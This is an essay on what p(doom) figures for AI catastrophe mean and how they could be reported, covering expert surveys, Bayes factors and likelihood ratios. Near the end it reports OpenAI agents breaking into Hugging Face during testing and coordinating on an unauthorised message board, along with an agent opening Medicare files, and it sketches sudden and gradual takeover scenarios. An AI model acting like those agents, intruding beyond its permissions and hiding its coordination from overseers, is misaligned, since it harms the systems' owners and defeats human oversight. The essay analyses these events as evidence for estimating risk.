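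If probability is a degree of support, the simplest account of the exchange is that Ines says some body of evidence makes catastrophe probable. She and Omar contradict each other if they both mean the public evidence, but if they haven't agreed on a body of evidence, this account faces the same problem as the contextualist's.

Buchanan and Dogramaci combine evidential probability with MacFarlane's relativism to avoid this. They argue that whether a belief is true can depend on something the belief is not about. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon, and whether each is right depends on the time zone, even if neither has heard of time zones. Likewise, they think, whether Ines is right that catastrophe is probable depends on evidence, but her belief is not about her evidence or anyone else's.

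In their theory, a probability claim is true or false relative to a pair ⟨w, i⟩. The world w supplies an initial prior, which they take from Williamson, and i is a body of evidence. The claim is true if it gives the probability that results from updating the prior of w on i. The theory says people should judge every probability claim by their own present evidence, including claims they made when they knew less. It also assumes that a body of evidence gives a claim only one probability. If Ines and Omar had the same evidence and still contradicted each other, one of them would therefore be wrong, whereas an expressivist would not have to say that either was wrong.

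The theory also distinguishes disagreement from criticism. When Omar says "No, it isn't", he isn't necessarily accusing Ines of reasoning badly, since her evidence may differ from his. He is criticizing her reasoning if he says "Your evidence doesn't make it probable". People who argue about p(doom) often confuse the two and treat someone else's low figure as proof of carelessness.

Like Williamson's theory, this account works only if there are facts about initial priors, but it does not require uniqueness. Climenhaga, following Titelbaum, distinguishes the dispute over uniqueness from the dispute over whether sentences like "catastrophe is probable" express the speaker's confidence. A permissivist could therefore agree with Buchanan and Dogramaci about much of what "probable" means.

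### Experiments on "might"

Relativists relied partly on their own sense that listeners who know better will call a "might" claim false. Knobe and Yalcin (2014) tested this in four online experiments, reported in *Epistemic modals and context*. In their main story, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his death. One expert examines the planted evidence and says he is dead, and another says only that he might be. The participants know he is alive.

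In one experiment, 130 people were more inclined to call the second expert's claim true than false. The same was true of another 123 people, who heard Fat Tony judge the experts and said whether they agreed with him. A further 82 people rated whether an expert was right to say "I was wrong" after the truth came out. The last experiment gave 159 people an example of MacFarlane's, in which Sally says that Joe might be in Boston and George then gets an email saying that Joe is in Berkeley. Participants agreed more strongly that Sally could appropriately take back her claim than that it was false.

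Khoo gave 60 people a version of the Fat Tony story. He asked half of them whether the expert's "might" claim was false, and the other half whether they would reply with something like "No, Fat Tony is alive." He also gave everyone a plain false claim about a colleague's location. Khoo and Philips (2017) asked instead whether at least one of two conflicting claims must be false. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell calculated or reproduced the averages for the other two teams, using the published version of Khoo and Philips's study.

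| Study | What people rated | Plain claim | "Might" or "could" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin | Fat Tony's verdict that it is true | 2.03 | 4.86 |
| Knobe and Yalcin | Fat Tony's verdict that it is false | 6.77 | 3.19 |
| Knobe and Yalcin | The expert was right to say "I was wrong" | 6.53 | 4.04 |
| Khoo | It is false | 6.10 | 2.42 |
| Khoo | I would answer "No" | 5.60 | 5.03 |
| Khoo and Philips | At least one of the two claims must be false | 6.03 | 4.13 |

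These results count against relativism in its standard form, which predicts that people who know Fat Tony is alive will call "Fat Tony might be dead" false. They also challenge the simplest contextualism. If the expert were only describing his own evidence, "No" should seem out of place, but people were nearly as willing to say it as in reply to the plain false claim. In Khoo and Philips's study, pairs of statements like "I have had breakfast", which don't conflict when different people say them, averaged only 2.64. Conflicting "could" claims were about midway between these and plain contradictions.

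Khoo's explanation fits this pattern well, because people can reject a proposal without thinking the speaker has said anything false. Expressivists can explain the pattern too. Yalcin thinks such sentences are neither true nor false, so participants have to guess what the question means. They may be answering whether someone with the expert's evidence could reasonably accept what he said. This is possible, but then it is hard to see which answers would have counted against expressivism.

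Katz and Salerno's *Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (2015) reports two studies that asked directly about disagreement, and the results did not fit the relativist's predictions. Beddor and Egan's *Might do better* later presented experiments supporting a flexible relativism, in which the relevant evidence need not be the assessor's own. This flexibility makes relativism easier to reconcile with the Fat Tony results, but the relativist then has to explain whose evidence matters, as the contextualist already did.

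Averages near the middle of the scale may also be misleading. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell reanalysed the earlier data and found that people were split between agreeing and disagreeing. They then gave 540 people 12 stories in which someone with more information overhears a claim. In one story, Jed has poor eyesight and says at 14:10 that a man approaching a coffee shop might be Fred. At 14:12 a guard with a better view sees that it can't be Fred. Participants said whether the claim was justified, whether it was true at 14:10 and at 14:12, and whether both speakers could be right.

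Participants also judged three imaginary people who had answered differently. One thought Jed's claim was true at first and then false, as a relativist would. Another thought it stayed true, and the third thought it had never been true. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell concluded that people interpret "might" in different ways, and that some of them change their verdict on a claim's truth as relativism predicts. Participants could tell truth from justification, so confusing the two is unlikely to explain the results. But on average, participants showed no strong preference about whether speakers should take such claims back, which is a problem for MacFarlane's rule.

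These results may not extend to p(doom). The experiments tested "might" or "could", not "probably", and in most of the stories the listener knows how things turned out, which nobody knows about AI. If people vary as much with "probably" as they do with "might", Ines and Omar may not mean the same kind of thing by the sentence they are arguing about. Researchers could easily run the test with three pairs of statements: one about whether catastrophe is probable, one about the speakers' own p(doom)s, and one about what a named report supports.

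### Questions for two people with different figures

Two people don't have to agree on a theory of "probably" before they can find out where they differ. They can replace the word with more specific questions:

- What number do you mean? Two people who both put the risk at 40% may argue over whether that counts as "probable".
- What would have to happen, by when, and on what assumptions about regulation? Each should then give a figure for the other's event. If those figures match, they were only talking about different events.
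- Is this your own confidence, or what you think the evidence supports? Have you already taken other people's opinions into account? If Ines states the result of her own arguments and Omar has moved his figure towards a survey median, they may agree about the arguments.
- What do you know that the other person may not, and what would your figure be without it?
- What would your figure be if you learned what the other person knows?
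- If you both considered the same evidence and still differed, which facts would you weigh differently, and would you call the other figure a mistake?

Suppose Ines and Omar are each stating how probable the evidence makes the same event. Ines, who has seen confidential test results, says 60%, while Omar, who has seen only public evidence, says 5%. Ines then estimates what she would say without the test results, and Omar says what figure he would give if the results are as she describes them.

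| Ines without the tests | Omar with the tests | What they differ over |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | Only the evidence they have |
| 60% | 5% | What the public evidence supports |
| 5% | 5% | What the tests show |

If the answers match the top row, Ines and Omar agreed all along about how much any body of evidence supports catastrophe, and Omar should move to 60% if he trusts Ines's description. In the middle row, the tests make no difference to either of them, so publishing the results would not bring them closer. In the bottom row, they disagree only about the tests, so they should discuss those. Real answers will usually be mixed, and it is hard for people to work out what they would think if they didn't know something.

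Two people can also disagree even when they give the same probability. Ines and Omar might both say 20% when only Ines knows the test results. If she would say 5% without those results and he would say 60% with them, they agree only because they have different evidence. Once she tells him the results, their estimates will be 40 percentage points apart.

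## The evidence behind published p(doom) figures

News reports of a p(doom) usually give a number and a sentence of context. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. He specified the event and the period, but not his assumptions about regulation.

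In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, apparently without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI, so someone who accepts it can still have a much lower overall figure. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody does, and puts the risk at 5% if somebody does, her overall figure is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%, or 18%. Similarly, a reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, says that some low forecasts probably assume governments will restrict AI. Citing those forecasts as a reason not to restrict it would be a mistake.

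### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The question included no date, conditions, or instruction on whether to take other people's opinions into account.

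Other respondents received one of two variants at random. One added "within the next 100 years", and its median was also 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the risk over all time must be at least as high as the risk in one century. The other variant asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. This event is narrower than the one in the original question because it excludes cases where people deliberately use AI to kill everyone, so no coherent person could think it more probable. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes the groups similar, so the wording probably affected the answers.

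The next survey appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The median doubled, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so when about half of them say 10% or more, a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the new survey, 51% gave at least 10%, averaged over the three versions of the question. In 2023 the share was between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question.

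AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so they don't reflect later events such as AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 or an OpenAI agent opening Australian Medicare files in 2026. AI Impacts invited people who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less at those venues than they used to.

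### A panel with two scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has more recent figures, from a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The event was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
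|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who wants a single figure for 2100 also needs the probability of each scenario. The event differs from the one in the AI Impacts surveys. It includes a disaster that kills a billion people but that civilisation recovers from, which Grey and Segerie would call catastrophic but not existential. It excludes a future in which few people die but humans permanently lose control.

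Sometimes "catastrophic" includes much milder outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The paper's 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known step-by-step estimate in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

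| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% |
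| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six numbers is about 5%. This format lets a critic accept five of the numbers and dispute the other, but small errors in the same direction compound. If each of the first five numbers should be a tenth higher, the right answer would be about 8%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He could have doubled the product by changing one step from 40% to 80%, or by multiplying each of the first five numbers by about 1.15, and the total alone doesn't show which. His original and revised totals are both now historical, since they are relative to what he knew before ChatGPT came out.

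The next table compares the best-known figures.

| Figure | Event | Period | Conditions | Date of evidence | Counts others' opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | Not stated | 2023 | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 10% | The same | Not stated | Not stated | December 2024 | Not stated |
| Expert panel, 2% or 10% | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | Not stated |
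| Carlsmith, 5% | Power-seeking AI disempowers nearly everyone | By 2070 | None | 2021 | Mainly his own arguments |
| Hinton, 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | September 2026 | Not stated |

### Own arguments and other people's opinions

The last column matters because a person can honestly give two different figures. Her own-argument figure is the probability she reaches by weighing the arguments and observations herself, while her all-things-considered figure also treats other people's conclusions as evidence. Carnap's requirement of total evidence favours using the all-things-considered figure for decisions, since other people's conclusions are part of what she knows.

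Figures based only on each person's own arguments are better for combining opinions. Suppose Ana's arguments lead her to 10% and Ben's lead him to 50%. Ana publishes 10%, but Ben hears her figure, moves halfway towards it and publishes 30%. A journalist who averages the published figures gets 20% instead of 30%, the average of the figures their own arguments led to, because Ana's opinion has been counted twice, once in her figure and once in Ben's.

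The same thing can happen in a large survey. If 600 of 1,000 respondents repeat the last survey's median of 5%, the new median will also be 5%, whatever the other 400 think. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. It warns that the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Anyone who treats the models' 10% as support for the experts' 10% may be counting one survey twice.

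### From 3.38% to 17.42% in a year

One forum author published both kinds of figure, with his calculations, in 2025 and again in 2026. In 2025 he gave probabilities to a list of claims that would each mean humanity avoids doom, such as that AI won't match humans by 2040 or that people will learn to align superintelligent systems. His own-argument figure was 37.5%. This seemed too high to him, so he applied three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. Multiplying 37.5% by their product, 0.09, gave 3.38%.

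A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, so it should multiply the odds, not the probability. A probability of 37.5% is equivalent to odds of 0.6. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. He multiplied the probability instead, which cut the odds to about 1/17 of their original value, when his factors justified only a cut to about 1/11. His method also could never produce a result above 9%, even if he had started out certain of doom. The factors may also count some evidence twice, because superforecasters already know that past predictions of doom failed.

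In 2026 his own-argument figure was 42.22%. He dropped two of the factors and replaced the third with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own figure. The result was 17.42%. Combining each year's own-argument figure with each year's method separates the two changes:

| Own-argument figure | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (2025) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
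| 42.2% (2026) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

His new view of the claims therefore accounts for between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points of the 14-point rise, and the new method accounts for the rest. Incidents in which AI systems broke into databases made him less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness. But his estimate rose from 20% to 30% that people would stop a dangerous system in time, because of how the public reacted to such incidents.

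Some of the reweighing was also a response to evidence. AI developers had begun to warn about the danger in public, and the superforecasters had given the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance. But he dropped the factor for failed predictions because he had changed his mind about an argument. He now thinks that religious prophecies are the wrong reference class for warnings by leading scientists, and that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

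He admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9% instead of 17.4%. The superforecasters were also estimating a different event, that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050. A reader who saw only the two headline figures might conclude that a year of evidence had made doom five times as probable.

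### Are the figures too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on p(doom) estimates. They consider three possible grounds for a probability: past frequencies, theory and personal judgement. They argue that past frequencies don't help because there is no suitable reference class, and that theory doesn't help because nobody has a model of AI catastrophe comparable to the physics astronomers use for asteroid impacts. They also see no reason to think that anyone's personal judgement is reliable here.

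Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters with good records on ordinary questions may not be as skilled at predicting very rare events, and that skill at rare events is hard to measure. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent disasters whose true probability is 0.01%, so her figures are 100 times too high. There is a 99% chance that none of the disasters happens, but if her figures were right, that chance would still be 37%. A record with no disasters would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 2.7.

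They also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts people owes them reasons they can assess, and that a number drawn from someone's intuition is not such a reason. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Another reader of Hanania gives the partial reply that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies. If so, a government needs only a rough figure. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics put the risk at about 0.1% and the concerned participants at about 20%, which is a much wider gap. A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to use numbers, because if it lets a company build a dangerous system, it is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

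Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against putting a survey median into a cost-benefit calculation. Their case is weaker against a rough range presented with its evidence, because people can assess the reasons for it. It applies equally to a confident estimate of 0.1% and one of 50%.

### Is p(doom) too vague to use?

A 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong was about the use of p(doom) in ordinary conversation rather than in policy. The original poster dislikes the term, mainly because people don't notice that they mean different things by it. The poster had met people who expected AI to kill almost everyone but gave a p(doom) of nearly zero, because they thought AI would keep a few thousand humans alive.

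The post also objects that a p(doom) treats people's choices as if no one could influence them. Someone may give a low figure because she is sure that humanity will see the danger and slow down. Her listeners may then conclude that there is no need to slow down, which is the opposite of what she thinks.

Several commenters replied that the speaker can define the term. Another said that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no clearer than "50%". A podcast host who asks all his guests for a p(doom) conceded that arguing over whether the figure is 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. He finds the question useful because more than a third of his guests give answers below 10% or above 90%, and he thinks this often explains their views on policy. One commenter responded to the concern about fatalism by saying that his own choices could change the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points, so he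 can estimate it like any outside event. That reasoning works for most individuals but not for a head of government, who should ask what the risk would be under each policy she could choose.

The commenters are right that a definition removes most of the vagueness about the event, but it leaves the evidence unstated.

### Respondents who have read little

A researcher who works on image compression may receive the AI Impacts survey without having studied the arguments about AI risk. Carnap's requirement is that she use everything she already knows, including that she has read little and that people who have read more disagree. She doesn't have to read the arguments first. She can reasonably answer 5%, but her figure has little weight in Keynes's sense, because it rests on little evidence.

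Good's theorem gives a survey respondent a reason to read more if reading takes little time or effort and she has a decision to make. But respondents usually have no decision that depends on their answer, so they may never do the reading. Surveys could ask how long respondents have spent on the question, what probability their own arguments suggest, and what probability they give after taking other people's views into account. Readers could then see whether the median comes from people who have examined the evidence or from people who have heard of an earlier median.

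### Employees who cannot publish what they know

An AI company employee's estimate may draw on evidence that the public can't see. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't tell how much either statement relies on confidential test results and how much on public arguments.

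The requirement of total evidence means that the employee should count the confidential results when forming her own credence, but it does not oblige her to publish them. If she says 30% without explanation, though, readers who have seen the public evidence cannot tell whether she knows something new or weighs the same evidence differently.

An employee who has seen her company's secret results could publish two figures, such as 10% on public evidence and 30% on everything she knows. A reader who trusts her would learn that the secret evidence is alarming, and roughly how alarming she finds it. But the gap between the figures reveals something about the results, so her employer may forbid her to publish both. In that case she could publish only the public-evidence figure, label it as such and say that she cannot comment on the rest. An outside inspector with access to the results could publish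 both figures for her if the company agreed.

A few public statements are a poor sample of what people inside AI companies believe. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, and those who stay may have reasons to keep quiet.

### A figure that names its evidence

A better statement would fill in the gaps in the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which asks for the event, setting, period, evidence and assumptions, also separates three outcomes: extinction, permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control. These can overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. The paper then divides the total probability by whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens:

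P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent outcome | catastrophe) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

The last term covers cases such as people gradually handing decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. The paper also warns that failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent, so even a well-defined figure may include a judgement that nobody can check by then. It gives no probabilities of its own, and those in this model statement are invented:

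> I put the probability at 8% that, by the end of 2100, AI will have caused human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an irreversible loss of human control. I assume companies keep developing and selling AI under roughly the laws of October 2026. If governments stopped the development of more capable systems, I would say 2%. Of the 8%, 4 points come from a sudden catastrophe, which I think has a 10% probability and a 40% chance of leading to one of these outcomes. The other 4 points come from a gradual loss of control. My evidence is what was public on 1 October 2026, mainly safety tests, companies' incident reports and the history of how governments have regulated dangerous technologies. I have seen no confidential results. I have studied the arguments about alignment closely, but I know little about biological weapons. From my own arguments alone, I would say 15%, but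 I lowered that figure because forecasters whose records I trust give much lower ones.

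## Reporting likelihood ratios instead of final probabilities

The model statement above gives an 8% probability of AI catastrophe and names the evidence behind it. But a reader with a different prior can't tell how much that evidence should change her own probability. The speaker could instead publish likelihood ratios, for example, that an incident was four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each reader would then multiply her own prior odds by 4.

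### Bans and decibans

Alan Turing worked with such ratios in 1940 and 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. His main statistical assistant was I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free evidence. Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing called the ratio the "factor in favour of a hypothesis". Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had published the formula in 1921, but Turing liked to work things out for himself. Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and Turing said he supposed so.

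Turing used logarithms, so that the codebreakers could add up evidence instead of multiplying it. He called a factor of 10 a ban, after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets on which the codebreakers recorded their scores. A deciban is a tenth of a ban:

weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

As in the earlier discussion of convergence, adding this to the prior log odds gives the posterior log odds.

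A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, and a ratio of 1/2 is about −3. Good thought that a deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was close to the smallest difference in evidence people can perceive. Keynes had used "weight" for the total amount of evidence on both sides. Good called this a "crummy concept" by comparison in *Weight of Evidence*.

One of Good's examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded as if it is fair, so each six adds 3 decibans. Any other result is 4/5 as probable if the die is loaded, so it subtracts 1 deciban. Ten throws with four sixes therefore give 12 − 6 = 6 decibans in favour of loading, a likelihood ratio of about 4.

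Evidence of the same strength for an AI catastrophe would have these effects:

| Prior | Prior log odds (decibans) | After adding 6 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −20.0 | −13.9 | 3.9% |
| 10% | −9.5 | −3.5 | 30.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 6.0 | 80% |

Working in decibans would have prevented the forum author's mistake of applying Bayes factors to his probability instead of his odds, because decibans can only be added to log odds.

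### Evidence without priors

Turing and Good expected people to add the weight of evidence to a prior, but the American statistician Richard Royall argued in his 1997 book *Statistical Evidence* that scientists could report the likelihood ratio alone. He separated three questions: what to believe, what to do, and how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. He thought only the last has an answer that doesn't depend on priors. This view is called likelihoodism. Its central principle, the law of likelihood, is that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

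Royall imagined turning over the top card of a shuffled deck and finding the ace of diamonds. This result is certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and has a probability of 1/52 if the deck is ordinary. The evidence therefore favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, or 17 decibans, but hardly anyone would conclude that the deck is rigged, because such decks are so rare. Royall suggested treating a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong, so a ratio of 4 would be weak.

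The ratio does not depend on priors here because each hypothesis fixes the probability of drawing the ace. Composite hypotheses, such as "the deck is a trick deck of some kind" or "AI will cause a catastrophe", do not fix the probability of the evidence, and Royall did not apply his law to them.

### Jane, James and the coin

A 2009 blog post, later reposted on LessWrong, brought the proposal to the online community that now debates AI risk. In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk imagine two people, Jane and James, who each toss the same coin five times. Both start with a 20% probability that the coin is unfair, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Jane gets five heads and raises her probability to 65%. James gets four heads and a tail and raises his to 39%.

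Jane's tosses have a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and James's have a ratio of about 2.5. Together they favour an unfair coin by about 19 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 19 gives odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of 83%, whereas averaging Jane's and James's probabilities gives only 52%. The correct probability is higher than either person's because each had seen evidence for an unfair coin that the other had not.

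A final probability can also hide which way someone's evidence points. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%. One started at 1% and found alarming evidence, while the other started at 20% and found reassuring evidence. A listener who hears only that both say 5% can't tell that the first researcher's evidence should raise her own estimate and the second's should lower it.

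*Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests memorising typical ratios for common kinds of evidence, such as experimental papers of a given quality. That would be hard for AI catastrophe, because nobody can check how often a given kind of evidence has preceded one.

### How forensic scientists report

Forensic science has adopted the practice. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline that requires experts who evaluate findings for a court to base their conclusions on a likelihood ratio. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the network wanted nearly sixty laboratories to follow these principles, and the institute had done so since 2010.

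The expert begins with two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. Before examining the material, she estimates how probable each possible finding would be on each account. She then reports the ratio of the two probabilities for what she found, as a number or in words that correspond to one. She must not state the probability that the defendant is guilty, or even that the prosecution's account is true, because those probabilities also depend on the rest of the case. If nobody can propose an alternative account, she must say that she can't evaluate the finding.

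The choice of which accounts to compare can matter more than the calculation. In one of ENFSI's examples, a suspect with a victim's DNA on his hands says it came from ordinary social contact. The DNA profile is vastly more probable if the DNA is hers than if it is a stranger's, but nobody disputes that it is hers. Reporting that ratio could mislead the court into thinking the evidence for an assault is overwhelming. The relevant ratio compares assault with social contact, and it may be small.

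In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), of the American standards agency NIST, object that the ratio is "subjective and personal". To compare glass on a suspect's clothes with a broken window, for example, an analyst has to assume a model of how the optical properties of glass vary within and between windows. Several models may fit the available data and give different ratios. A juror applying Bayes' theorem should use her own ratio, and Bayesian theory doesn't require her to adopt the expert's. Lund and Iyer want experts who report a ratio to show how much it varies across all reasonable models.

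Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, say it is a straw man to claim that jurors are expected to copy the expert's ratio. In their account, the expert explains how she reached the ratio, lawyers cross-examine her, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies it. They also argue that a ratio has no "true value" because it describes someone's state of knowledge.

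Even on this defence of the courtroom practice, the ratio is personal, so replacing a p(doom) with a likelihood ratio does not by itself remove personal judgement. Williamson and other evidential theorists could still hold that the evidence has a correct ratio that people may misjudge. Forensic scientists can test their methods on samples whose source they know, and Gittelson and colleagues cite such tests to show that experts' ratios are not arbitrary. Researchers cannot test likelihood ratios for AI catastrophe this way because there are no past AI catastrophes to test them on.

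It is also unclear how well jurors understand likelihood ratios. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025) reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics support the likelihood ratio framework, but concludes that existing research does not settle how best to present them.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the hack lasted several days and the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

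The likelihood ratio for this event is the probability of an intrusion at least this serious by July 2026 if an AI catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability if none is. A worried researcher might estimate these probabilities at 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3, while a sceptic might estimate them at 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. They disagree only about how likely such an intrusion would be in a world where AI turns out well. The worried researcher thinks that developers able to prevent a catastrophe would probably have contained these agents. The sceptic expects careless tests and bad accidents with any powerful new technology, including those that people eventually learn to control.

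More facts could bring their ratios closer together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wanted investigators to find out, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If the cause was one badly designed training run that OpenAI could easily correct, such an accident is less surprising in a world without a catastrophe, and the worried researcher should lower her ratio.

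ENFSI's DNA example applies here. The agents' records may make it millions of times more probable that AI agents carried out the attack than that human hackers did. But nobody disputes that agents did it, so that ratio is irrelevant to whether a catastrophe is coming.

### The August alignment result

The other event is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the results. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's general abilities, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design methods for the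 same benchmarks, and their methods did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

An optimist might say that this result had a probability of 0.3 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if not, a ratio of 0.5, reasoning that success is more probable in a world where AI can do much of the work of making AI safe. Someone else might say 0.45 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.9, because the agents worked on failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published three months earlier, warns that automated research on less measurable problems could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. One would expect to see encouraging benchmark results before that kind of catastrophe.

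The table combines the two events, treating them as independent. The same person is sceptical about the intrusion and optimistic about the alignment result, and both people start at 10%.

| Person | Ratio for the intrusion | Ratio for the alignment result | Combined | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Sceptical | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that people can disagree about the ratios as well as the priors. The same events raise one person's probability and lower the other's, as with the rival frameworks discussed under Solomonoff's theory.

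*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a LessWrong post, questions the habit of arguing in probabilities and likelihood ratios. In the comments, its author describes another approach, exploring how people's ways of thinking about human behaviour lead them to interpret the same evidence about AI differently. The two people in the table would probably learn more from describing the worlds they have in mind than from repeating "3" and "1.2", but the ratios help them find out which event to discuss.

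### Catastrophe as a bundle of scenarios

People can get different likelihood ratios even when they agree on how probable the evidence is in each possible future. Suppose an AI catastrophe could happen in only two ways. In a sudden takeover, AI agents that ignore their developers' limits seize control. In a gradual loss of control, mostly obedient systems take over so many decisions that people can no longer take them back. Suppose also that everyone agrees that an intrusion by AI agents has a probability of 0.8 if a sudden takeover is coming, 0.2 if a gradual loss of control is coming, and 0.4 if there will be no catastrophe.

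The probability of an intrusion given catastrophe is an average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by how probable each scenario is if there is a catastrophe:

| Weight on sudden takeover | P(intrusion given catastrophe) | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 1.85 | +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 | 0.65 | −1.9 |

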